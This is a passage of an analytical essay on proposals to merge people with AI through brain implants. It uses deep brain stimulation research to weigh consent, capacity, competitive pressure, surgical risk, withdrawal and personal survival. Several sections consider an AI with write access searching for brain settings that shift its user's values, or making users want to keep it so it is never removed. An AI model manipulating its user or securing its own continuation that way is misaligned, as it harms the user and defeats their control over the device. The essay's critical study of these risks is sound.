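A duty of loyalty helps less when nobody knows what is in the user's interest. Synofzik already owed his patient this duty and, out of concern for him, refused to make him happier, but an equally loyal doctor might have agreed to try 3.5 volts for a month. The woman with the thalamic electrode asked for less access and then for more, and a loyal device would have needed a way to choose between her requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the AI should warn users and offer alternatives instead of overruling them, and should pause if they seem confused or pressured. This would have suited the man in Tübingen, but it would probably have done little for the woman, who knew that the stimulation was harming her.

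An AI's loyalty to its user also doesn't make merged people treat everyone else well. The law limits what lawyers may do for their clients, and it would have to limit merged AI systems too, so legislators would also set some of the systems' goals.

Write access also creates a security risk, because anyone who took control of the device could change the user's brain activity.

If the user sets the device's goals, as advocates of merger might propose, its designers still have to choose between the user's earlier and present wishes, as with Bob and Tom. Following earlier wishes would have kept the Tübingen patient at his agreed 3 volts even if he later had good reasons to change, and following present ones would have given the woman her stimulator back. The designers could instead let a doctor, a company or a court decide difficult cases, but the user would then be acting partly on someone else's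 judgment. Designers of an ordinary chatbot also have to choose whose wishes the AI should serve. Merger leaves that choice unresolved, and if the device has write access, a bad choice can also change the user, who might then no longer object to it.

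## Can a person give valid consent to merging?

An adult might know about all these problems and still want to merge with an AI, and people are normally free to take risks with their own bodies. But a surgeon or a company needs more than a yes. In medicine, valid consent usually has five conditions:

1. Information: the person hears about the procedure, its risks and the alternatives.
2. Understanding: the person grasps what they hear.
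3. Capacity: the person is able to weigh the options and communicate a choice.
4. Voluntariness: nobody forces or manipulates the person into agreeing.
5. Freedom to withdraw: the person can change their mind later.

*Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says the usual reason for requiring consent is that patients are typically the best judges of their own good and care about it more than their doctors do. This reason has limits even in ordinary medicine, since doctors respect a patient's refusal of treatment when the patient's family thinks treatment is best. The reason is weaker for a merger, because the device could change what the person considers good.

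### What doctors tell patients and carers

Carers of Parkinson's patients often say that nobody prepared them for changes in behaviour. Cavallieri and colleagues reviewed nine interview studies with 117 carers. One wife said that if doctors had warned her about personality change, she would have recognised it and acted sooner. Another had wondered why the neurologist kept asking about gambling and drinking. She understood only when her husband began acting on every impulse, and she hadn't known that changing the stimulator's settings could stop it.

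In Mosley's study of patients with psychiatric symptoms, patients and spouses felt unprepared despite receiving information before surgery. Selecting such patients probably exaggerates how often preparation fails, but Thomson's team didn't select their Parkinson's patients this way and also found that awareness of the risk of personality change appeared limited.

*Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease*, an interview study of American patients, found that about 10 percent had feared personality change before surgery, and that the fear often went away after they talked more fully with their clinician. The reassurance was probably justified for most of them, but mania and new impulse-control disorders do occur. Clinicians should therefore probably leave patients a little worried, and they should tell families what to look for.

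*Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* lists four things that patients and research participants want to know about a brain device: how it may affect their health and daily life, what ties the company, researchers and doctors have to each other, what happens to their brain data, and who will look after them and the device long term. Someone considering a merger would also need to know the AI's goals and how much its developer can change them.

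This information would soon be out of date, because developers update AI systems so often that a consent form signed in January might describe a system that no longer exists in December. A stimulator delivers much the same kind of pulses for years, and doctors can draw on several hundred thousand earlier devices when they describe the risks. The first merged people would have no such record. The company could ask for new consent at every major update, but people routinely accept new software terms without reading them, and the person answering would already be merged.

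### Do people understand what they agree to?

Dougherty points out in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that patients regularly fail to understand basic facts that doctors disclose to them. In a small study, Anna Wexler's laboratory interviewed 22 Parkinson's patients who had agreed to take part in a neuroscience experiment during their stimulator surgery. *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports how many of them correctly recalled each part of what they had agreed to.

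| What patients recalled correctly | Share of the 22 patients |
|---|---|
| One of the study's two risks | 23% |
| Its purpose | 36% |
| Its benefits | 36% |
| What it would involve | 50% |
| That it would not treat their illness | 100% |

These patients were recalling an experiment added to their treatment, and they may have paid more attention to the risks of the treatment itself. They may also have understood the experiment's risks when they agreed and forgotten them later. All of them remembered the most important point, that the experiment wasn't for their benefit. But Shaw and colleagues report that patients across several studies of deep brain stimulation recalled key consent information poorly and tended to overestimate the benefits. If valid consent required full understanding, much of ordinary medicine would be done without valid consent.

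The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that for some decisions even perfect information would not be enough. Her example in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* is the choice to have a child. People naturally decide by imagining what being a parent would be like for them, but Paul argues that this method fails because nobody can know that before becoming a parent. The experience may also change what they care about, so the preferences they use to decide may not be the ones they have afterwards. She calls such experiences transformative. People who choose to remain childless because of how they imagine parenthood have the same problem.

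In the standard theory of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a woman thinks a merger has a 70 percent chance of going well and a 30 percent chance of going badly, and she rates a bad result at −20. If a good result is worth 10 to her, merging scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and she should do it. If a good result is worth only 5, merging scores −2.5, and she shouldn't. Better research could improve her probability estimates, but on Paul's view, she can't find out whether a good merger is worth 5 or 10 by imagining it.

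In one of Paul's examples, a person has to decide whether to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say it's wonderful, but they now judge by a vampire's preferences. The first merged people may well recommend merging, but they would likewise be judging by a merged person's preferences.

Paul thinks such a choice can still be rational if the person values discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out to be good, as Bykvist (2015) explains in a review of her book *Transformative Experience*. That might suit an explorer, but it is a poor reason to adopt merging as a way to keep AI safe, because curiosity about the result has nothing to do with whether the person's values survive.

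*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that new experiences usually resemble familiar ones. Someone who has looked after a niece knows something about parenthood, often enough to estimate how desirable it would be. This argument applies fairly well to deep brain stimulation. Patients can talk to people who have had it for ten years, and many already know from their medication how it feels when a treatment affects their mood. The argument applies less well to merging, at least for the first few thousand people. Using a phone or chatbot resembles having a link with only read access, but it is not much like having an AI adjust one's motives directly.

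In *Transformative Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang separates choices that lead to a transforming experience from choices that transform people through the act of choosing. She suggests that the first kind, which Paul describes, raises no difficulty for the standard theory. A post on a BMJ blog argues that informed consent requires people to receive and weigh the relevant clinical information, and has never required them to know exactly who they will become.

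The practical reply seems right about medicine. If Paul's argument invalidated consent to brain stimulation, it would also invalidate consent to many operations, and to motherhood. Zhao and Lin accept this, noting that serious illness, mastectomy and childbirth can be transformative too. But they think that valid consent to an implant and its surgical risks doesn't settle what should happen years later, when the device may feel like part of the person. They cite a study by Schicktanz and colleagues in which potential users of brain-computer interfaces hoped for independence and worried about privacy, but none expected a device to become part of their sense of self.

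### Who is able to decide?

Depression can make people hopeless and obsessive-compulsive disorder can make them terrified, which raises the question of whether they can consent to brain surgery. Recent reviews give different impressions. Shaw and colleagues say that patients with psychiatric or neurological disorders may have impaired capacity, but Torres Díaz and colleagues say that existing studies consistently show that typical candidates with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder can give valid consent. They add that writers keep repeating the opposite concern without strong data.

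The reviews disagree less than they seem to. Shaw's main examples include anorexia nervosa, in which people may deny that they are ill or be unsure whether they want to recover, and children with severe Tourette's syndrome. Neither is much evidence about adults with depression. Sremic and colleagues also note that clinics screen people before surgery and usually turn away those with psychosis, dementia or severe untreated depression. The good results for capacity therefore partly reflect whom clinics choose to treat.

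Before patients in the Australian state of Victoria could have stimulation for depression, the law required three members of a mental health tribunal to assess whether they were suitable and able to consent. *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain* reports that most participants understood the treatment reasonably well and felt well prepared, but most found the hearing stressful and burdensome. The paper suggests the requirement could stigmatise people with mental illness, since patients with Parkinson's disease, who often have cognitive problems, don't face it. It might be fairer to give everyone a less intimidating version of the check.

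Healthy adults would normally have the capacity to agree to a merger initially. The harder decisions come later, when a merged person has to agree to a software update or to keeping the link. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a literature review, notes that some treatments may alter the brain processes people need in order to consent. Mania is one example, and the Dutch patient's doctors dealt with it by asking him while the stimulation was off. A change in values would be harder to detect, because tests of capacity only check whether people can understand and reason.

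### Can people bind their later selves?

People might protect themselves with an advance directive, a set of instructions for a time when they can no longer make their own decisions. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) consider how directives might work for people who link their brains to each other. Someone could specify that the link must end if it takes them too far from their core values. The same instruction would suit a merger with an AI.

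Zohny and Savulescu also describe how an advance directive could fail. A woman with Parkinson's disease agrees to deep brain stimulation, with a directive that treatment must preserve her personality. Her movement improves, but she becomes more impulsive and takes up new interests. Doctors offer an adjustment that might reverse the change. She refuses because she likes her new hobbies and her new self. Her directive doesn't fit this case because it is designed for people who can't decide for themselves, and she is competent.

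A stronger instrument is a Ulysses contract, in which people ask others to overrule them later even if they object. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Such a contract is easiest to justify when people can predict that something will distort their judgment. It might have helped the woman who begged her family to limit her access to her stimulator and then demanded it back.

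Zhao and Lin argue against binding people in this way. They are mainly concerned with research participants who agree to have an implant removed at the end of a trial and later want to keep it. They point out that a change of mind does not prove that someone has become less able to decide. The person may also know more after living with the device. In medicine, competent people can generally override their earlier instructions, and Zhao and Lin would give participants' present wishes substantial weight.

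This is convincing for a device that only reads brain activity, like the seizure-warning implant whose user resisted its removal, but less so for one that can also alter brain activity, because the device might have caused the person's wish to keep it. If the rule is always to follow a competent person's present wishes, a system that makes people want to keep it will never have to be removed.

A limited contract might avoid the worst problems of both options. Before merging, people could agree to regular pauses in which the AI stops influencing the brain and someone independent asks them whether they want to continue. The contract would require them to accept the pauses but not removal. This resembles Glannon's suggestion for the Dutch patient, except that the person couldn't refuse the review once merged.

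Pauses also have problems. Slow changes in the brain might persist after the current stops, and a person who relied on the link might feel so helpless without it that they would agree to anything to get it back. Zohny and Savulescu also imagine two merged people who separate for a few hours each week and then oppose an antidepressant that their merged mind wants. Someone has to decide whether those few clear-headed hours should outweigh the rest of the week. They probably shouldn't for an ordinary medicine, but when the question is whether to stay merged, they may be the only hours in which the AI isn't influencing the answer.

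### Desperation and competition

Many people who have deep brain stimulation have run out of other options. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 74 percent of researchers said that making sure patients understand and can consent was among the most pressing ethical concerns. Some worried that patients feel pressure to join a trial because nothing else has helped, or because the person running it is their own doctor. One said the treatment can look like a "silver bullet" to patients.

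Desperation doesn't by itself make a choice involuntary. People with a burst appendix are desperate too, but few people doubt that they can consent to surgery, which gives them an option beyond the few their illness has left them. But desperate people may mistake a 40 percent chance of improvement for a promise, or feel unable to refuse a doctor they depend on. A second opinion from someone outside the trial could help with both problems.

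Healthy people would face a different kind of pressure, to keep up with colleagues who have implants. In his 2026 TED talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix argued that people are on the verge of merging with machines and should "eat the AI". He predicted that someone at work will get the implant first and that others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones. "But eventually, you won't," he told the audience, because the advantages of integration "will be hard to compete with" (quoted in a Politico article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

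Phoenix presented this as a forecast, and it may be a good one, but it describes people who give in after first deciding against the implant. Suppose two equally good colleagues are competing for a promotion worth 10 points to each of them. Getting a link takes away 3 points for money, time and risk. If only one of them has a link, that person is certain to win. The table shows the average result for one colleague.

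| | Colleague has no link | Colleague has a link |
|---|---|---|
| Stays unlinked | 5 | 0 |
| Gets a link | 7 | 2 |

Whatever the colleague does, merging is worth 2 points more than not merging. If both therefore merge, each ends up with 2 points instead of the 5 each would have had if neither had merged. Both consented without being threatened, yet both would have preferred a rule against merging.

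The example ignores any benefit of the link other than beating a colleague. If the link also improved each person's life by more than 3 points, both would gain from merging, and the pressure would matter much less. Smartphones may be like this for many people. Although a smartphone is easier to give up than an implant, many people find that their employer, bank or child's school expects them to have one.

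A patient with Parkinson's disease loses nothing when someone else gets a stimulator, but each person who merges with AI can put those who refuse at a greater disadvantage. The neurologist who offers a stimulator also didn't cause the disease, whereas OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs and develops the kind of AI that people might merge to keep up with. Musk's companies likewise make both an AI and an implant. This doesn't mean these companies build AI in order to sell implants, and their competitors would build it anyway. But Altman argues that people must merge or fade away, which would put very strong pressure on anyone deciding, and the choice looks less free the more convincing his argument is.

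UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Under the recommendation, states should prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to use neurotechnology for enhancement, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. According to a guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions, use at work must be strictly voluntary, workers must actively opt in and be able to opt out at any time, and employers should consult workers and decide jointly with them beforehand.

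These rules would stop an employer from ordering staff to get implants. They would do less to relieve the pressure on staff whose employer simply promotes whoever produces the most. To remove that pressure, a government would have to stop employers from rewarding work done with a link. Such a ban would be hard to enforce and would remove much of the reason to have a link. The Recommendation also isn't legally binding, only guidance that states may use for their own policies (UN News, 2025).

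Soldiers would find it even harder to refuse than office workers. *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States* notes that a report by the research organisation RAND on military brain-computer interfaces stressed the need for informed and voluntary consent. An army that feared opponents who had merged with AI would struggle to uphold this principle.

### Operating on healthy people

Valid consent doesn't oblige surgeons to operate, because they also have to judge whether the likely benefit justifies the risk. Torres Díaz and colleagues collect complication rates for deep brain stimulation from several groups of patients.

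| Complication | Rate |
|---|---|
| Bleeding in the brain | 0.5 to 3% |
| Infection connected with the hardware | 2.8 to about 10% |
| Any hardware problem, including infection | 6.7% of 519 patients |
| Further surgery because of a complication | 6.3% of 426 patients |

All of these patients were ill, and most in the large studies had Parkinson's disease. Healthy volunteers would probably be younger and might do better. Surgeons also improve with practice. In the group of 519, complications fell from 23 percent among the first hundred patients to 7 percent among the last hundred. But bleeding, the most serious risk, occurred in 2.2 to 2.6 percent of cases among people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who are usually younger than Parkinson's patients, so youth may not reduce that risk much. These rates are for deep electrodes, and some merger devices might need less invasive surgery or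 none.

McConaghy's plan needs millions of users. At the rates in the table, a million operations would cause 5,000 to 30,000 brain bleeds and 28,000 to about 100,000 infections. Many patients with these complications would recover fully, but some would be disabled or die.

Illness makes such risks worth taking because the patient has so much health to gain. Doctors often measure this gain in years of life adjusted for health, where a year in full health counts as 1. Suppose an operation has a 2 percent chance of a disaster that costs the patient 10 healthy years. The expected loss is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 years. If the operation raises a sick woman's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.75 for ten years, she gains 1.5 years, far more than the expected loss. A healthy woman who starts at 0.98 can gain at most 0.2 years over the same period, so by this measure her gain can at best equal the expected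 loss.

Defenders of enhancement can object that the measure ignores what healthy people want. A link might bring them non-health benefits such as knowledge, money or pleasure, and the law lets adults climb mountains and have cosmetic surgery. This is a fair objection to a ban, but it doesn't show that a link is worth the risks. It also depends on the person being able to predict the benefits, which Paul's argument puts in doubt.

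Merger as an alignment strategy is also meant to benefit people who don't merge. Doctors sometimes accept risk to a healthy person for someone else's benefit, as in kidney donation. But a kidney donor can expect the transplant to work and often knows who will receive it. One person's merger would hardly affect whether AI turns out to be safe, and nobody knows whether a million mergers would. Until there is better evidence, a surgeon who operated on healthy people to protect humanity would be exposing them to a definite risk without knowing whether it would help.

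Governments have few specific rules here. In its text, UNESCO asks them to decide which enhancements are acceptable, which are off limits and which need strict conditions, according to Inside Privacy. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues go further and call for a moratorium on implants without a medical purpose. This would also protect people from the competition in the promotion example, since nobody would fall behind by refusing an implant.

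### Can a merged person leave?

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, gives participants the right to withdraw at any time without reprisal. People in a drug trial can withdraw by no longer taking the pills, but people with a brain implant may need another operation, and they may not want to lose the device just because they are tired of tests. Zhao and Lin therefore want to treat withdrawal from a study separately from consent to removal, so that people could leave the study and keep the implant with proper support. They would also ask participants at intervals whether they still consent, and have an ethics committee keep reviewing their cases.

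China has issued three sets of relevant ethical guidelines since 2024. Zhao and Lin find that they protect the right to withdraw but don't explain how it works for an implant, or what to do if participants change their minds about removal. Hubei Province has set a price of 3,139 yuan, roughly $450, for removing an invasive brain-computer interface. Zhao and Lin fear that removal will become the default unless there is a similar arrangement for people who keep their implants.

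Keeping a stimulator running takes more surgery, because the generator has to be replaced when its battery wears out. A standard battery lasts around three to five years, while a rechargeable one can last 15 or more. Suppose each replacement carried a 2 percent chance of infection. A 25-year-old who lived to 85 and needed a new generator every four years would have 14 replacements, and the chance of at least one infection would be 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25 percent. With a generator that lasted 15 years, there would be three replacements and a chance of about 6 percent. Healthy people would usually get their implants younger than Parkinson's patients do, so they would have many more years in which something could go wrong.

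People with implants also depend on someone continuing to make the parts. Second Sight sold the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people a limited form of artificial vision. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that the company had stopped supporting it after running short of money. More than 350 people around the world had Second Sight's implants. If an implant failed, its owner could leave it in place or have it surgically removed.

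Another company, Autonomic Technologies, made a stimulator for cluster headaches, attacks of extreme pain on one side of the head. The company collapsed in 2019 and left more than 700 people without support, as Liam Drew described in Nature in 2022. These patients had consented to the risks of a device, but probably few had considered that they would depend on a start-up's next round of funding.

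Companies could set aside money or buy insurance to pay for patients' care if the company failed. Manufacturers could also agree on standard connectors, as pacemaker makers did decades ago, so that one company's generator would work with another's leads. According to *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States*, American neuroethics reports have raised the question of what researchers owe participants after a trial. Patients reasonably want to know who will maintain the device, and a company that can't tell them should probably not implant it.

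A merged person would need all this and the AI as well. A fund that pays for batteries wouldn't keep a large model running, and a company might retire a model because a newer one is cheaper. An independent body could hold the model and its software and keep them running. But this would be expensive, and an old model without security updates might be dangerous to have connected to one's brain.

Leaving voluntarily could be just as hard. A person who had used a link for ten years might have built a career on it and let other skills lapse. If more and more of their thinking took place in an artificial network, as one research proposal imagines, disconnecting it might resemble a brain injury. They would still have a legal right to withdraw, but it would be much harder to use than the right to stop taking a pill.

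### People who never agreed

A stimulator also affects people who didn't choose it. In the study by Lewis and colleagues, more than half of carers rated their own well-being negatively a year after the operation. Another carer, quoted by Cavallieri and colleagues, lived with a man who gambled by telephone. When he said it was his own business, the carer replied that an empty bank account would be a problem for them both.

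Relatives' objections shouldn't always prevail. A woman in Schüpbach's study wanted her husband to be the way he was when he was ill, because then he was "always nice and docile". He was surely entitled to recover. People also marry, emigrate and change careers without needing their families' permission. Cavallieri's team recommend involving partners in the decision and supporting them, which seems about right. Partners should be able to ask questions and prepare, but not to veto the decision.

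Children raise a different problem, because parents would decide for them. According to the guide from UNESCO's national commissions, healthy children shouldn't receive neurotechnology to improve their performance. If merged adults dominated the job market, parents would have a strong motive to ignore this advice, much as some now pay for tutors from an early age. If a parent had already merged, the link might also have influenced the values behind their choice.

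Merger as a strategy for humanity would affect everyone. A farmer who never wants an implant would still live in a world where merged people made many of the important decisions, and would bear some of the consequences if the AI had changed those people's values. Nobody can get the consent of eight billion people, and no large technology has had it. Societies normally settle such matters through politics, and people who lose a vote accept the result because they can argue and vote again. Doing so would be harder after a merger, since merged people could become far more powerful than everyone else.

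Political approval also can't replace individual consent. A parliament can decide whether to license brain links, but a majority has no right to force anyone to have one. Under the UNESCO text, which 194 states negotiated, each person is free to refuse neurotechnology at any time. Most advocates of merger also want it to be voluntary. But if their strategy needs nearly everyone to take part, it will fail when enough people refuse. If it needs only a few, those few will be taking a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

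## How far does evidence from patients apply to merging with AI?

Anyone deciding whether to merge with an AI, or whether to let others do it, would have to rely mostly on evidence from people who had a different intervention. Patients with stimulators are ill. Their devices have no goals and send simple pulses to one small region, often close to circuits for mood and motivation that a merger might never touch. Some of these differences would tend to make patients change more than merged people would, in which case evidence from deep brain stimulation (DBS) would overestimate the risk to value preservation, but others would tend to make it underestimate the risk.

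### Ill patients and healthy users

Some of the changes families notice in patients come from Parkinson's disease and its drugs, and would not happen to a healthy person. People with the disease also seem to have a typical temperament, which research cited by Wilt and colleagues describes as cautious, industrious and less drawn to novelty. If stimulation makes such a patient bolder, it may only be moving him back towards the average. Both points suggest that evidence from DBS overstates the risk to healthy people.

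On the other hand, recovery may lead patients to report fewer unwelcome changes than healthy users would. A woman who can hold a cup again has good reason to like her stimulator and to tolerate being a little short-tempered because of it. Michael Fox's preliminary results on depression also suggest that stimulation which relieves an illness may harm people who don't have it.

Researchers have begun to test brain stimulation in healthy subjects. Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025), in *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, aimed ultrasound through the skull at the reward area where Mr. B., the Johnny Cash fan, had his electrodes. According to the review *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation as an Emerging Treatment for Substance use Disorder*, this changed how 26 healthy volunteers learned from rewards and how their brains responded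 to them. Baker, Toth and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation of arousal and performance of a healthy non-human primate*, used adaptive deep brain stimulation to regulate a healthy monkey's alertness. Learning from rewards in a laboratory task is very different from holding values, but the volunteers' results are good evidence that healthy brains also respond to this kind of interference.

Because the patients were ill, there is good reason to doubt that the rates of change reported in them would apply to healthy people. But their illness doesn't give us much reason to think healthy people wouldn't change at all.

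### Crude pulses and precise signals

A stimulator repeats the same pulse to all the tissue within a few millimetres, so it can't deliver a message. *Mechanisms of DBS* reviews a theory that it causes an "informational lesion", meaning that the steady pulses drown out the signals that would normally pass through the area.

Many unwanted effects of deep brain stimulation (DBS) probably occur because the current spreads into neighbouring circuits, which a more precise device could avoid. The risk of accidental changes from merging with AI is therefore probably lower than the risk from DBS.

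Precision also makes it easier to change someone on purpose. In the monkeys described in *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, electrical stimulation of a reward area shifted choices in both directions. Sites towards the front tended weakly to have one effect and sites towards the back the other. A device that could only stimulate the whole area would mix these effects, but one that could target specific sites could be used to shift choices in a chosen direction.

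The timing of stimulation matters as well as its location. In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 people with epilepsy who learned lists of words while researchers stimulated their left temporal cortex, at the side of the brain. In some sessions, software read each person's brain activity and triggered the current when it predicted they were about to fail to store a word. Recall improved by 12.4 percent. In other sessions, the current came at random moments, and recall did not reliably change. Both kinds of session used much the same type of pulse, so the improvement seems to have come from the information the software used to time the pulses.

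A merged AI would have far more information than a deep brain stimulator has. That information would be welcome if the AI's designers wanted to help someone's memory, but if the AI learned to adjust motives, decades of experience with badly timed pulses would lead us to underestimate the risk.

### Would a link to the cortex be safer?

Commercial brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) sit mostly on or in the parts of the cortex that control movement and speech. Researchers also stimulate the cortex, but *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* notes that they have mainly used fine cortical stimulation to supply sensations. A person who feels a false touch on a robotic hand can look at the hand and see that nothing is touching it. Evidence from the subthalamic nucleus probably greatly overestimates the risk of a link that stayed in such areas, which is the best reason advocates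 have for discounting the DBS findings.

However, it doesn't cover the whole cortex. Josef Parvizi's two patients suddenly felt determined to persevere when he stimulated the cingulate cortex, and Itzhak Fried's patient found everything funny when he stimulated her frontal lobe. Deep stimulation may also work largely through the cortex. Widge, Zorowitz and colleagues found in *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control* (2019) that current deep in the brain strengthened a rhythm in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, while patients worked on a difficult task. The two areas belong to the same circuits, which a device can stimulate from either area.

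The safety of a cortical link depends on which part of the cortex it reaches. An implant that moves a cursor can stay in the area that controls the hand, but a merger in which the AI's suggestions feel like one's own thoughts, as Tim Urban imagined, would probably have to reach the areas involved in weighing options.

### Does a device with goals do more?

People worried about merger sometimes argue roughly like this:

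1. Stimulators have no goals, yet they sometimes shift what people want.
2. An AI with goals could look for the shifts that suit it.
3. So an AI could shift what people want more than a stimulator does.

The argument has an unstated premise that the AI's write access to the brain is comparable to the stimulator's. Suppose a stimulator has five settings, which shift a person's preferences by 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 points on some scale. A doctor who chooses a setting only for its effect on tremor will cause an average shift of 2, if the two effects are unrelated. An AI that picks the setting with the largest shift will cause a shift of 6. But if the AI's link reaches only the hand area, where the available shifts are 0, 0.5 and 1, it can cause a shift of at most 1, which is less than the doctor's unintended average.

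The argument fails for a read-only implant, which has no stimulation settings to search. Evidence about electrodes also has no bearing on how the AI might influence the person through words.

Goals can also reduce the risk. An AI that aimed to leave the person's values alone would look for the setting with a shift of 0, which a careless doctor might miss. The argument supports the conclusion that a goal-directed device has a wider range of possible effects than a stimulator, some better and some much worse. Whether the AI would cause the worse effects depends on its training, and the case of Tom and his chess problems shows how ordinary training for satisfaction could lead it to do so.

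The AI would also need feedback on whether its adjustments were working, and brain signals may not provide it reliably. In *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface*, a system estimated people's pain from brain scans and used the estimates to try to reduce the pain. When people used mental strategies to help the system, the signal it depended on became a less reliable measure of pain. Lu and Miao note that a signal can also drift over months or years as the brain changes around the electrode. Unreliable feedback would also hinder an AI looking for a user's weak points, which gives the user some protection, though better software could reduce it.

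There is a little evidence about choosing a stimulation target in order to change a desire. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* describes trials in which doctors aimed ultrasound at the nucleus accumbens of people with severe opioid addiction. Craving in response to drug cues fell by about 90 percent. Seven of eight patients were abstinent after 30 days, and five after 90 days. No one received a sham treatment for comparison, so hope and attention could explain part of the result. The patients also presumably wanted to be rid of the craving. If controlled trials confirm even half the effect, though, the second step of the argument will look stronger, because researchers who deliberately looked for a way to change a desire will have found one that doesn't require opening the skull.

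Researchers have most firmly tied the electrical current in deep brain stimulation to shifts in mood, urges and the speed of decisions. Those shifts aren't enough to support certain conclusions about convictions.

### Which findings bear on which design

"Merger" covers several quite different devices, and the DBS evidence fits some of them much better than others.

| Design | Can it change brain activity directly? | DBS findings that apply | What DBS leaves open |
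|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only implant | No | Surgical risks and dependence on the maker | Influence through what the AI shows the user |
| Writing implant with fixed settings | Yes | Hasty choices, mania, new urges, people failing to notice changes; all depend on the site | Effects of more detailed signals |
| Adaptive implant run by an AI | Yes, in response to what it records | All of the above, plus the difficulty of choosing a target signal | What an AI learns to do when it can adjust its user |
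| Gradual replacement of brain tissue | Yes, and it takes over the tissue's work | Only that altering a circuit can alter behaviour | Whether the person survives |
| Close reliance on a chatbot, no implant | No | None directly | Nearly everything |

The writing implant is the closest match to deep brain stimulation. If its electrodes sat near the subthalamic nucleus and its pulses resembled a stimulator's, doctors could use the existing complication rates almost unchanged, but few people would call that a merger. Adding an AI that adjusts the pulses would make the device more like what advocates want but less like anything patients have tried, because approved adaptive stimulators follow rules that people set in advance.

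Using a chatbot may not count as merging with AI, but some researchers think of it in similar terms. *Position* (2026) uses the phrase "symbiotic cognition" for a person and an AI that do complementary mental work and check each other, without an implant. It argues that this arrangement works well only if someone designs the coordination between them. Conversation can change the values of people in this position. Evidence from DBS patients can't show how often that happens, but experiments with chatbots can. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that the effects of such relationships depend on dose and exposure. The steering in the title refers to the AI's network, not a person's brain.

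### Would the person survive?

Replacing parts of the brain may not preserve the person, let alone their values. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019) that people who enhance themselves radically might end their own lives without knowing it. If microchips can't be conscious, someone who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave behind an unconscious copy. Even if chips can be conscious, the resulting being might be somebody else.

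Whether a person could survive a move to silicon depends on what a person is. People can't survive it if they are essentially their brains and bodies, but they can if they are essentially their memories and psychological make-up, provided these stay intact. On a third view there is no self, so there is nobody to survive or die. Schneider says that many transhumanists, including Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, hold a version of the psychological view called patternism, on which a person is the computational pattern that the brain carries out.

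Schneider's objection to patternism comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but he climbs out of the scanner in his old one, still with the tumour. The android has the same pattern and also believes it is Jake. They can't both be him, so having the right pattern isn't enough to make someone Jake. Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time. Under that requirement, the man in the scanner is Jake, but the android was never a way for him to survive.

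The objection is convincing about scanning and copying. It is weaker against gradual replacement, where surgeons would replace a little tissue at a time. There would never be a second Jake, and his path through space and time would be unbroken. Someone who believes that people are their brains would still object, and so would anyone who doubts that chips can be conscious. Patternists would have to ask how much the pattern had changed.

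Evidence from DBS can't help us choose between the brain view and the psychological view of survival. A stimulator leaves nearly all of the brain in place and most of a person's memories and beliefs intact, so both views imply that the patient survives. Even after a real replacement, hearing someone say "I'm still here" wouldn't settle the question, because a perfect successor would say that whether or not the original person had survived.

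Alignment also doesn't guarantee that the person survives. Jake's android might share all his values and vote, give and love as he would have, yet Jake would still be dying. An advocate who cares only about keeping AI on humanity's side could accept that outcome, but few volunteers would.

### What has stimulation improved?

Merging with AI is supposed to make people more capable, and most of the evidence on this also comes from patients. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes temporarily in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and many of these patients agree to take memory tests while the electrodes are in place.

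In *Memory enhancement and deep-brain stimulation of the entorhinal area* (2012), Suthana and colleagues had seven patients learn where to find landmarks in a virtual environment. On half the trials, the researchers stimulated either the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, or the entorhinal area, which supplies much of its input. Patients later reached landmarks faster and by shorter routes if they had learned them during entorhinal stimulation, but stimulating the hippocampus made no difference.

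Four years later, Jacobs and colleagues reported the reverse in *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (2016), for both spatial and verbal tasks. The review *Neuroprosthetics* suggests that the two teams' electrodes were in slightly different places. That is plausible, because in *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity*, stimulating the right entorhinal area raised the share of portraits people remembered by 12 percentage points, while stimulating the left had no effect. But seven patients are also few enough for chance to matter.

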